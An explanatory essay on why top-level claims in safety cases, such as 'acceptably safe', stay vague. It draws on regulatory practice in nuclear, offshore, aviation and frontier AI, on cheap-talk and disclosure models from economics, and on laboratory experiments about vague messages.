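# Why top-level safety claims stay vague: organizational and regulatory incentives

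## What makes a top-level safety claim vague?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft write them, and developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to do the same. The conclusion of a safety case, called the top-level claim, is commonly something like "the system is acceptably safe". Regulators grant licences, boards approve launches and commanders let aircraft fly on the basis of this claim, yet it is often so vague that nobody could say what would show it to be wrong. The vagueness can suit a company that wants approval, an official who has to give it, a lawyer worried about liability, or a manager who has already decided to go ahead. It is much harder to establish whether claims stay vague for that reason than to show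 that their wording is vague, because doing so requires evidence of people's motives.

### Claims, argument and evidence

The top-level claim rests on narrower claims, which are broken down further until each rests on evidence a person can inspect, such as a test result or a maintenance record. The argument is the reasoning that connects the levels and explains how the evidence supports the claims. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* uses the example of the claim that aircrew are competent for their task. Three narrower claims support it: the crew are qualified, they have flown recently enough, and someone periodically assesses them. The evidence includes course reports, flying records and proof that supervisors check the logbooks every month.

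*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds two more parts: the objectives that define "safe enough" and the scope within which the case holds. It also describes the starting presumption that the system is unsafe until the case persuades the reader otherwise.

The company responsible for the system normally writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. In British nuclear power, the licensee writes the case and government inspectors assess it. Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the licensee chooses the format but is expected to provide a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. In British defence, a contractor often drafts the case, the procurement project owns it, and a safety committee and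 sometimes an independent auditor review it. A "duty holder", the person who answers for the risk to life, decides whether to use the equipment.

The Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines what it means to sign a safety case report. To "agree" a report is to confirm that it fairly represents the situation as far as the signatory knows. To "endorse" it is to confirm that it meets policy and good practice, and to "authorise" it is to release it and accept responsibility. None of these is an independent finding that the system is safe. A regulator's acceptance isn't one either. It means the regulator has decided that the case meets the legal requirements, and under the ministry's guidance the project remains responsible for safety. The guidance also treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case.

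Safety cases belong to goal-setting regulation, which sets an outcome and requires the company to show how it meets it. Prescriptive regulation specifies the means, such as the thickness of a pressure vessel's wall, so an inspector can check compliance with a gauge. British workplace law was largely prescriptive before 1974. Legislators wrote rules industry by industry, usually after an accident, and could not keep up with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 set general goals, and British practice now expresses the central one as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that a company must reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The change gave companies freedom over design and made them responsible for wording their own safety conclusions.

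Nuclear power adopted the approach early. The Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, and a 1965 Act introduced licensing that required safety cases. The offshore industry followed after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators submit a safety case for every installation, according to Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), and regulations followed in 1992.

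### Which finding would make it false?

A claim is vague if its wording does not settle which findings would make it false. A reader can test this by asking the author what those findings would be and checking whether the answer follows from the wording.

The claim "the aircraft is acceptably safe to operate" is vague because it sets no limit on acceptable risk. If inspectors find fuel seeping from pipe couplings across the fleet, the claim's author can reply that acceptable safety allows for some seepage. If an aircraft then catches fire in flight, the author can reply that "acceptable" never meant "zero risk". The author could give both replies honestly because the claim doesn't rule out either event.

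Under ASEMS, reviewers are asked to challenge a safety case's evidence and arguments throughout a system's life "in an attempt to refute them". Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recorded failure of a type that was claimed to be impossible. An undercutting challenge only weakens the link between the claim and its support. Because a vague claim rules nothing out, it is more or less immune to rebuttal, and reviewers can only object that its support looks weak.

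The Military Aviation Authority examines almost the same aircraft sentence and warns that an argument built beneath it will almost certainly fail unless the writer defines the aircraft, the operation, the environment and "acceptably safe". The aircraft needs defining because those in one fleet can carry different modifications and equipment. The manual leaves the decision about what is acceptably safe to the duty holder, who has to confirm that risks are ALARP and tolerable and balance the remaining risk against the reward. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly defines "acceptably safe" to mean that the system meets its safety requirements adequately enough for the responsible people to sign off and accept it. The requirements give this definition real content, but it is partly circular, because "adequately" is defined by their willingness to sign off, which is supposed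 to depend on whether the system is safe enough.

A stricter model exists. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international vocabulary standard for this field, a claim is a true-false statement that limits the value of an unambiguously defined property, and limits the uncertainty about that value, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. Rewritten along those lines, with figures invented for illustration, the aircraft claim might run:

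"Over the next twelve months, for this aircraft type at its current modification standard, on training flights without air-to-air refuelling, the rate of in-flight fuel fires is below one per million flying hours, with 95 per cent confidence."

| Addition | What it commits the author to |
|---|---|
| Hazard: fuel fire in flight | A fuel fire now counts against the claim, however well everything else went. Every other hazard needs its own claim. |
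| Rate: below one per million flying hours | "Acceptable" has a ceiling. The author has to justify it, and somebody has to count fires and hours. |
| Period: twelve months | The claim expires. Renewing it means looking again at older aircraft and newer data. |
| Operating conditions: current standard, training flights, no refuelling in the air | Nobody can use the claim to justify other flights. A new role for the aircraft needs a new argument. |
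| Confidence level: 95 per cent | The author has to show that the evidence is strong enough to support the rate. A short record without fires will not do. |

The last row requires more evidence than it seems to. If fires occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T flying hours is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate of one per million flying hours with 95 per cent confidence, from fire-free flying alone, that chance has to fall to 0.05, which takes about three million hours. A fleet that flies 20,000 hours a year would need 150 years. The author therefore needs other evidence, such as component tests, analysis of where fuel could reach a hot surface, or records from similar aircraft. This need was hard to see in the original sentence because a few years without a fire look like decent support for "acceptably safe".

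A single fire would not strictly disprove the new claim either, because at the maximum rate this fleet would have about a 2 per cent chance of at least one fire in the year. But a fire would be surprising enough that the author would have to explain it or withdraw the claim.

A numerical claim about fuel fires covers only that hazard, so a full case also needs a claim that the list of hazards is complete, which is hard to test. A precise figure may also be unsupported. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) drafts a case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI system to write its product code. The top-level claim has a target of 1 in 10,000 and a window of three months, but the paper's own list of objections includes that nobody had derived the target or assessed confidence in it. Such a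 claim passes the falsifying-finding test but is still unsupported, though readers can at least see that fault.

Barrett and colleagues also apply something close to the test for vagueness. Their draft takes the term "basic situational awareness" from a Google DeepMind safety case, where it refers to how much an AI system knows about its own circumstances. They object that the term is too imprecise to determine what would satisfy or defeat the claim, and that this leaves room to design or interpret tests to reach a desired conclusion.

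### Honest uncertainty and harmless generality

An author can state a claim precisely and still have little confidence in it. More evidence can reduce that uncertainty, but a vague claim needs to be reworded. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses a calculus that shows the difference. It splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With r findings for the claim and s against, and the usual setting for a true-false question, belief is r/(r+s+2), disbelief is s/(r+s+2) and uncertainty is 2/(r+s+2). After one favourable finding, belief is a third and uncertainty is two thirds, and further findings reduce the uncertainty.

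The calculation only works if people can agree on whether each finding counts for or against the claim. Suppose inspectors check ten couplings and find eight dry and two seeping slightly. If the claim is that a coupling picked at random will seep less than a stated amount, and both leaks exceed it, every analyst gets belief of two thirds, disbelief of a sixth and uncertainty of a sixth. If the claim is that the couplings are "acceptably safe", one analyst may count the leaks against it and get the same result. Another may treat slight seepage as normal wear, count all ten findings in favour, and get belief of five sixths, no disbelief and the same uncertainty of a sixth. The two analysts disagree about what the claim means, so inspecting more couplings would not settle it.

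Some authors defend loose wording as the honest response to uncertainty. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer might argue that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. They accept that upper claims "tend to be vague" and that a threshold in words leaves significant room for interpretation. They still choose words, because nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold for such systems and a number would suggest rigour that the methods lack. The unexplained 1 in 10,000 for the fictional robotics company shows that this worry is fair. It is a reason to avoid invented numbers, but a claim without numbers can still specify what would defeat it. For example, a lower-level claim in the same template is that the model did not score above a named baseline on a named set of tasks. An author who is unsure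 of a rate can also give a wide range, which the ISO definition allows.

The example from Goemans and colleagues also shows why a broad top-level claim need not do harm. Hawkins gives a clearer example, in which the top-level claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". On its own, this is as vague as the aircraft claim. But attached notes identify the pump by its design document and routine use by the user's guide, and they define "adequately safe" to mean that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Claims about the three listed hazards follow: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Someone could show the top-level claim to be false by finding a cheap, effective precaution against infection that the maker had left out. People could still disagree about what is "reasonably" practicable, but they would be arguing about a particular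 precaution and its cost.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) openly treats the broad claim as a placeholder for more specific ones. A placeholder is harmless if the safety case's author has to give it up when a claim beneath it fails. If the author can keep "acceptably safe" by pointing to some other reassurance, the top-level claim never depended on the specific claims.

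A top-level claim may use a broad word for ordinary reasons. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on automated vehicles, describes safety as an "open signifier", a term that lets engineers, assessors and the public talk to one another while they mean different things by it. It proposes claiming "absence of unreasonable risk" instead and explaining how that relates to safety. This claim doesn't promise zero risk, but "unreasonable" needs a definition as much as "safe" did. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues that the need for precise, shared meaning grows with the criticality of the system.

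### Three grades of evidence about motive

Anyone can test a claim for vagueness from the document alone. Calling it strategic ambiguity also requires evidence about the writer's reasons, since the term means that someone left a statement open to several readings for their own benefit.

The best evidence of a motive is a record in which someone states it, such as an email, meeting minutes, testimony, or a published explanation. For example, Goemans and colleagues explain why they avoided a numerical threshold, and their stated reason is innocent. People can misdescribe their own reasons, so a private note from before a dispute deserves more weight than a justification written after it.

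A pattern that fits an incentive is only weak evidence that the incentive caused it. If companies worded their claims more loosely in papers that a court might read than in papers for their own engineers, fear of liability would be a natural explanation, but the pattern could have other causes. Similarly, loose claims might cluster around new technology because companies have the most to gain from them there, or because nobody knows how to measure the risk.

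The weakest evidence that an incentive made a claim vague is an outsider's inference, in which a critic reads a loose sentence, works out who benefits and concludes that the benefit was the reason. The inference may be right, but it rests only on the wording and the incentive. Barrett and colleagues point out only that an undefined term leaves room to steer a test, and they don't accuse anyone of having done so.

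Records of motives tend to surface when an inquiry goes through an organization's files, as one did after the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in 2006. The reader of an AI company's risk report usually has only the published text. Because the best-documented motives come disproportionately from disasters, they are a poor guide to how common such motives are. For the same reason, the lack of a record in an industry that no inquiry has examined is weak evidence of innocence.

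## Why would a well-informed company choose a vague claim?

Even when there is no record of a company's motives, theory can show when it would gain from a vague claim. Research on organizations explains why people inside a company might prefer vague claims, and economic models of communication explain when an outside reader would learn little from whatever the company wrote.

### Agreement now, denial later

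In 1984 the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg challenged the assumption that organizations work best when their members speak clearly. People at work have several, often conflicting, goals, and he argued that ambiguity can serve those goals better than clarity. It promotes what he called "unified diversity", in which people agree on the same words but understand them differently. It also makes organizational change easier, and it amplifies what people already think of the speaker, which protects those in privileged positions.

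Suppose a chief engineer, an operations manager and a company lawyer all have to sign a safety case claiming that an aircraft is "acceptably safe". The engineer may take this to mean that the design meets its requirements. The manager may think it means that the aircraft is no worse than the one it replaces, and the lawyer may think it means that the company has done what the law requires. All three can sign without settling which meaning is right. If the claim gave a maximum rate of fuel fires, they would first have to agree that the rate was low enough, and one of them might refuse.

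A vague safety claim helps a company after an accident, because the company can deny having promised what critics now read into the claim. A respected company benefits most, since readers who think well of it will have interpreted the claim favorably.

Other researchers doubt that ambiguity leaves everyone free to hold their own reading. In a 1996 case study of a small design company, summarized in the Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication*, Markham objected that junior staff may be unable to speak freely against a manager's interpretation. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) report that some scholars treat ambiguity as a resource for getting people to act together, while others see a lasting problem that is hard to fix because nobody knows what to remedy. Both could be true of the same safety case, if people sign it because a sentence is vague and then disagree again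 when somebody has to decide whether a leaking coupling should ground the fleet.

### How much can a regulator learn from a biased company?

Eisenberg's account doesn't require anyone to mislead an outsider, but economists usually start from a conflict of interest between someone who knows the facts and someone who has to act on them. In a "cheap talk" model, the sender can say anything without penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an informed sender in this position reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

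Their model fits a safety approval fairly well. Let a system's true safety be a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The company knows θ and the regulator doesn't. The regulator grants a permission level a, also between 0 and 1, which might stand for how widely the company may use the system. If the regulator knew θ, it would set a equal to θ, but the company would prefer θ + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the permission level and its own ideal.

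Exact reporting fails even when the bias is small. With b = 0.1, a company whose system is at 0.3 wants a permission of 0.4. If the regulator believed the reported figures, the company would report 0.4. Knowing this, the regulator would discount every figure, and the company would inflate its figures further. Broad categories can still work because claiming a higher category would bring more permission than the company wants.

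The size of the categories follows from the company's position at each boundary. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching slides on cheap talk, gives the condition. On hearing a category, the regulator sets the permission at its midpoint. A company exactly on the boundary θₙ has to be indifferent between the category below and the one above, so its ideal, θₙ + b, must lie halfway between their midpoints. Rearranging gives

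θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b.

Each category is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width w and there are N categories, their widths add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N categories are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Boundaries | Permissions granted | Regulator's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
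| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.26, 0.50, 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.15, 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.29 |

(The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between the permission and the true safety.)

At b = 0.1, two categories are possible because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is below 1, but three give 1.2, which is too high. A company at the boundary of 0.3 wants a permission of 0.4. The lower message leads to a permission of 0.15 and the higher to 0.65. Both miss by 0.25, so the company is indifferent. A company at 0.29 prefers the lower message and one at 0.31 prefers the higher, so neither has a reason to misstate its category. At b = 0.25, two categories give exactly 1, so they are no longer possible. Only one message remains, and the regulator learns nothing from it.

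The categories are widest at the top. Even with a bias of 0.02, the most favorable message covers everything from 0.64 to 1, so the regulator learns least about the systems with the strongest safety claims.

The company would do better if it could bind itself to report the exact truth. At b = 0.1, its average loss with coarse messages is about 0.041. If it could bind itself, the regulator would always set the permission at θ and the company would lose only b², or 0.01. Its messages stay coarse because the regulator has no reason to believe finer ones. This differs from strategic ambiguity, in which the speaker benefits from leaving a claim open to interpretation.

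The model also doesn't predict loose wording. A category such as "between 0.3 and 1" is imprecise, but it isn't vague in the sense used so far, because a true value of 0.2 would make it false. In cheap talk, the words hardly matter. A company could write "0.83" for every system in the upper category, and a regulator who understood the habit would still grant 0.65. But if the regulator believes an exact figure no more than "acceptably safe", the company gains nothing by giving one, and even a small risk in being precise could lead it to choose the looser phrase.

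Two results in Wolitzky's slides show that what a company can credibly say depends on what it wants. If a sender always wants approval, whatever the truth, and the receiver can only say yes or no, the sender's messages carry no information. Yet such a sender can sometimes make a believable comparison. In an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take one at most. Truthfully saying which is better raises the seller's chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and makes the buyer better off too. By the same logic, a company that would be happy to have either of two designs approved could credibly tell a regulator which is safer, even if nobody would believe its statement of how safe that design is.

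Imperfect communication can even help both sides. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) added random errors to the Crawford and Sobel model and found that a small amount of noise could improve the outcome for almost every level of bias. They credit the idea to Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time and that the sender releases in only one of two situations. If no pigeon comes, the receiver cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this uncertainty makes the sender willing to use it. A company might likewise admit more if its admission were slightly deniable. The comparison is loose, though, because the noise in these models is random, whereas a company chooses its own wording.

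Real companies also face penalties for misreporting. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) studies senders who can lie but are penalized for it. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, bases the penalty on a private standard instead, such as an internal model or checklist score that only the sender sees. The penalty might come from conscience, internal discipline or legal exposure. He finds that even a very small penalty can bring the receiver close to full knowledge, although senders inflate their reports heavily and the receiver has to allow for that.

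Bertomeu also compares rough labels with labels that come with a number. When the two sides' interests differ moderately, a label with a number works better than either alone. When their interests nearly match, both sides do better with the label alone. The labels are already narrow categories in that case, and adding numbers shifts their boundaries and makes them coarser, which loses more information than the numbers add. A company and a regulator who want almost the same thing could therefore settle on words without numbers, even if neither is hiding anything.

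### When silence counts as bad news

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what a biased company would reveal. They assumed that readers can verify whatever a company discloses, so the company can withhold information but not lie.

In a simple example, companies have safety scores from 0 to 5, all equally likely, and each can publish its score or stay silent. If readers assumed that a silent company was average, at 2.5, every company scoring 3 or more would publish. The silent companies would then have scores of 0, 1 or 2, with an average of 1, so a company with a 2 would publish as well. That would leave an average of 0.5, and a company with a 1 would publish. In the end only companies with a 0 would stay silent, and readers would know that silence meant a 0. Economists call this process "unravelling".

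The argument applies to imprecise statements as well as silence. A sceptical reader who sees "between 3 and 5" asks why the company didn't say 4 or 5 and assumes 3, so the company gains nothing from giving a range.

Several of the conditions hold for individual pieces of safety evidence. If a regulator knows that a company ran a pressure test on its fuel couplings and the safety case leaves out the result, the regulator should assume the result was bad. The conditions fail more often for the top-level claim. Nobody can readily check a very low accident rate, as the three million fire-free hours in the fuel-fire example show. Disclosure also has to be free, but a precise figure may bring legal penalties if it proves false.

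The reader must also know that the company has the information. From outside, a company that never measured how fast its couplings seep looks the same as one that measured and got an unfavorable result. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, note that it may be too burdensome for a regulator to find out which happened.

Vague wording breaks a further condition, because a reader can assume the worst value in a range only if the range has a lower limit. "Acceptably safe" has no such limit, unlike "between 3 and 5", so two equally sceptical inspectors could assume quite different worst cases. The company could then reject either assumption as a misreading.

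### Vagueness in place of lies

Even when the other conditions hold, unravelling depends on readers being suspicious enough. Two laboratory experiments tested how people use imprecise messages and how readers respond.

Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, recruited 96 people, mostly economics and business students at Tilburg University, to play 21 rounds of a game in changing pairs. Each pair could contribute to a shared project whose value was 0, 0.75 or 1.5. Only the "leader" knew the value. The "follower" saw whether the leader contributed before making their own decision.

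When the value was 0, everyone did best by holding back, and when it was 1.5, everyone did best by contributing. The middle value created a dilemma. Each player earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did, but a follower who held back while the leader contributed earned 100 and left the leader with 30. A leader who wanted cooperation therefore had good reason to hide the middle value.

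The experimenters compared a version without messages, a version in which leaders had to name a single value, and one in which they could also name several values or send a blank. The last two differed sharply when the value was 0.75:

| What leaders said when the value was 0.75 | Single values only | Vague messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The true value | 28% | 28% |
| A single false value | 72% | 32% |
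| Several values, or a blank | not available | 40% |

Vague messages replaced lies, while the share of messages that told the exact truth stayed the same. Some people who would otherwise have lied evidently preferred to say something that wasn't false. The vague messages still weren't candid, because leaders rarely used them when the news was good. When the value was 1.5, about three-quarters of leaders contributed and stated the value exactly. When a leader contributed and said "0.75 or 1.5", the value was 1.5 only about 7 per cent of the time, although leaders used that message too rarely for the figure to be reliable.

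Most followers did not treat vagueness as a warning, as a careful follower would have. After a leader contributed, followers did the same 71 per cent of the time if the message was "0.75 or 1.5", 79 per cent if it was blank, and 87 per cent if it was "1.5". These differences were not statistically significant. Vagueness alone doesn't explain this behaviour, because followers also contributed 74 per cent of the time after leaders openly said "0.75", compared with 33 per cent in the version that allowed only single values. With more messages to interpret, followers seem to have relied on leaders' actions and largely ignored their messages.

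The vagueness did not harm the pairs either. They earned about 86 to 88 per cent of the maximum possible in all three versions, because hiding the middling value kept people cooperating. But in a safety approval, a hidden weakness may harm someone outside the pair, such as a passenger.

### Do readers discount a vague disclosure?

Deversi and colleagues tested readers more directly, with messages that had to be true. At a Munich laboratory in 2017, 158 people played 15 rounds as a sender or a receiver, with a new random partner each round. The sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and earned more the higher the receiver guessed, while the receiver earned more for an accurate guess. In the "precise" version, senders could reveal the exact number or say nothing. In the "flexible" version, they could also give any range that contained it.

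If some receivers are naive, a sender with a 2 does best to say "2 to 5". A sophisticated receiver will guess 2, but a naive one will take the midpoint, 3.5. Senders with a 3, 4 or 5 chose the predicted message more often than any other from the start, and those with a 2 did so after the first five rounds. Senders with a 1 more often stayed silent.

Deversi and colleagues classed 57 per cent of receivers as sophisticated, meaning that they guessed at the bottom of the range, and the rest as naive, meaning that they guessed at the middle. To compare guesses about different ranges, they put the bottom of each range at 0 and the top at 1, and treated silence as the full range. On this scale, the average guess was about 0.25 and the average true value was 0.13. Receivers did discount imprecise messages, but only about half did so consistently, and the overall discount was too small.

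Receivers improved with practice. Their average guess fell from 0.32 in the first five rounds to 0.19 in the last five, although they still overestimated. They learned the true number after every round, so a receiver who guessed 3.5 and then learned the number was 2 could work out what "2 to 5" usually meant.

Requiring precision had mixed effects. Senders disclosed something 75 per cent of the time in the flexible version but only 51.5 per cent in the precise one, because those with low numbers kept quiet. But naive receivers' average error was about a quarter of a point smaller under the precise rule. Across all receivers, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance. Deversi and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement of 0.16 points when they kept only the 70 per cent of exchanges in which senders had behaved as the theory predicted. They chose that restriction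 after the fact, so this is weaker evidence than the result for naive receivers.

### From students to engineers and regulators

The findings about senders probably carry over better than those about readers. Engineers and managers have more to lose from an outright lie than students playing for about 15 euros, so a true but uninformative sentence should appeal to them at least as much. Serra-Garcia and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert Jackall, who reported in 1988 that bosses and subordinates seemed to follow a rule of thumb that the more troublesome the problem, the drier and vaguer the public language for it. Jackall was describing managers in general, so his observation doesn't show how often people follow this rule when writing safety cases.

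Regulators should be harder to mislead than the student readers. They are specialists, they deal with the same companies for years, and they can ask what "acceptably safe" means or demand the test results, whereas the receivers in Munich could only guess. But those receivers improved while learning the truth 15 times in under an hour. A regulator who approves a system with a very low accident rate may wait decades to find out whether the approval was too generous, and an accident-free record in the meantime would seem to confirm a trusting reading of the claim. We can't tell from either experiment whether the regulators' advantages outweigh this lack of feedback.

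The messages also differ from real safety claims. In both experiments, a message counted as vague if it named several possible values, so it had clear limits that "acceptably safe" lacks. Serra-Garcia and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Agranov and Schotter that is closer to real safety claims, because it compared phrases such as "x is high" with stated ranges. The two worked about equally well when only a few loose phrases were available, but people did worse when there were many. A regulator who reads "acceptable", "adequate", "tolerable" and "sufficient" in different safety cases is closer to the situation with many phrases.

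The largest gap between these experiments and real companies is that every sender knew the true value exactly. A company often doesn't know how safe its system is. Deversi and colleagues acknowledge that an organization may use vague language to convey real uncertainty, in which case forcing it to be precise would leave readers overconfident. A sender in Munich who said "2 to 5" knew the exact number, but a company that gave such a range for its own system might either know that the answer was 2 or have no better estimate.

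## How does loose wording help a claim get past a regulator?

A regulator can ask what a claim means, so a loosely worded claim gets through only if the reviewer doesn't insist on a definition. Reviewers have practical reasons not to insist, and British offshore law doesn't require them to decide whether the platform is safe.

### From draft to agreement

Suppose an oil company relies on a valve to cut off the gas if a pipe bursts on its platform. In its safety case, the company could claim that the valve closes within ten seconds, or that it closes "promptly enough to limit a release".

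With a ten-second limit, the reviewer knows which evidence to ask for. The company has to produce its test records, and a single fourteen-second closure would disprove the claim. The company would then have to repair and retest the valve, or defend a longer limit by recalculating how much gas would escape. Either could delay production, because operating a platform without an accepted safety case is an offence.

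The same test record doesn't contradict "promptly enough". A reviewer who considers fourteen seconds too slow has to propose a limit, justify it for that platform and defend it against engineers who know the platform better. The loose wording moves the work of setting a standard from the company to the reviewer. The reviewer can move it back by asking the company to define "promptly", but a reviewer with a deadline and no reason to suspect the valve may let the phrase stand. The company then considers fourteen seconds prompt enough, while the reviewer assumes something nearer ten. This is Eisenberg's "unified diversity", but between two organizations instead of within one.

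The wording also matters after the review. British offshore operators have a legal duty to conform to their accepted safety cases. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells inspectors in its guide *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* that officials should not normally exempt operators from this duty. An inspector who times the valve at fourteen seconds can enforce a ten-second limit, but would have to argue over whether fourteen seconds counts as "promptly". A company that doubts it can always meet a limit therefore has a reason not to write one down.

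*Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) describes an audit of 100 offshore installations that HSE published in 2007. HSE's inspectors found that many installations had performance standards for safety equipment that were too generic to measure. They gave maximum valve closing times and maximum leak rates as examples of measurable criteria. One company had used the same standard on all its installations even though their equipment differed. Installations need an accepted safety case to operate, so acceptance had not prevented the problem. However, companies may have written some of these standards after the review or in documents outside the safety case. The companies' motives are unknown, and a company might copy a standard to save effort rather than to avoid scrutiny.

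### Acceptance is not approval

When HSE accepts a platform's safety case, it finds that the document contains the required information and makes a reasoned case for health and safety. This is less than approving the platform in the everyday sense, which would mean examining it and finding it safe. HSE leaves whether to accept a case to its inspectors' professional judgement and warns them that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe".

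HSE's legal adviser considers three conditions a reasonable basis for the decision:

- There is no evidence on the face of it that the company is breaking safety law over a major hazard, unless the breach is trivial or the safety case includes a plan to fix it.
- The safety case contains all the facts that the regulations require.
- Its demonstrations are not deficient. They would be if, for example, the company had identified hazards so poorly that its decisions about risk were unsound, or if it could reasonably practicably reduce the risk further.

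The standard of proof is modest. To "demonstrate" something in a safety case means to show it, not prove it. HSE expects inspectors to use professional judgement instead of extensive scrutiny. Inspectors rely on the document and the company's clarifications and amendments without verifying them, so HSE treats an intentionally inaccurate or misleading safety case as a serious breach. Independent specialists check safety-critical equipment, but under a separate scheme that the company has to run.

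An inspector can apply all three conditions without deciding whether "the platform is acceptably safe" is true, so a vague top-level claim can pass if the material supporting it is adequate. Vague wording is also safer for the company than a false figure, because an inspector would struggle to prove that a phrase with no settled meaning was intentionally misleading.

However the company words its conclusion, an inspector who can name one affordable precaution it left out still has grounds to refuse the case. Reviewers can also press for better answers. HSE's *Framework Diagram*, revised in 2022, allows the decision date to be extended if the company's response is inadequate or late, so pressing for a definition takes up both sides' time.

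According to HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)(Safety Case etc) Regulations 2015* (2015), in July 2015 new regulations replaced the 2005 regulations for most offshore oil and gas operations, but the 2005 regulations still apply in internal waters such as estuaries. The new regulations also rely on acceptance.

### What the regulator gains

The company has the test records, the design calculations and the engineers who built the system. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), part of a US study of safety rules for hazardous industries, lists this kind of imbalance as a drawback of safety-case regulation, because an agency may lack the expertise to review each firm's plan and how the firm carries it out. A reviewer in that position would find it hard to defend ten seconds over fourteen, and can avoid the argument by accepting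 a looser phrase.

Regulators may also have too few staff. Officials from Britain's Department of Energy inspected Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before it exploded. Lord Cullen, whom Steinzor quotes, found the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" and thought persistent understaffing and inadequate guidance had made them less effective. The department also sponsored the oil industry. Responsibility for offshore safety moved to HSE after Cullen's report.

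A company's delivery schedule can also pressure the regulator. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final investigative report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes a dispute over another Boeing aircraft, the 787. Boeing wanted to stop fitting copper foil that protected the wing fuel tanks from lightning, and it had built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before getting permission. On 22 February 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) office that oversees Boeing rejected the change. A week later, after Boeing appealed, FAA managers reversed the decision.

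That June, an FAA employee wrote in a memo that managers were delegating a safety assessment to Boeing simply because the agency could not "support the airplane delivery schedule". Ali Bahrami, a senior FAA official, told the committee's staff that Boeing had taken the financial risk by building the wings first. The memo is evidence of pressure to approve, as one dissenting employee saw it. It doesn't show that anyone preferred vague wording, but a reviewer under the same pressure would be reluctant to reopen the meaning of "acceptable" late in a project.

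A regulator that endorses a figure has to answer for it. If it accepts a risk of one death per thousand workers a year and a worker dies, critics can call the figure a licence to kill. If it instead accepts a claim that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", it can blame the company for falling short.

American regulators do tend to avoid such figures in binding rules. With help from three colleagues, Steinzor found only two cases in which an agency had come close to using one. In one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) presumed that a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 from airborne benzene was acceptable but refused to make it a rigid limit. Steinzor believes regulators are right to distrust the methods behind such numbers, much as Goemans and colleagues distrusted numerical thresholds for AI. Fear of blame would also lead regulators to avoid these numbers, so the avoidance alone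 can't show which reason mattered.

### Should the United States have copied the British model?

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, a presidential commission recommended facility-specific rules similar to the North Sea safety case, as Hopkins recounts in *Explaining "Safety Case"*. Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, opposed the idea, mainly because of the secrecy of safety cases and the amount of risk that British regulators tolerated. The engineer Nancy Leveson, by contrast, criticizes the kind of reasoning that safety cases encourage.

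Secrecy makes a vague claim easier to sustain because it excludes readers who gain nothing from a quick agreement and might ask what "acceptable" means. Only company officials and their consultants, the regulator and sometimes a worker representative could see a complete British safety case, whereas American pollution permits are public. Steinzor wanted auditors, insurers, investors and campaign groups to be able to hold companies to their documents.

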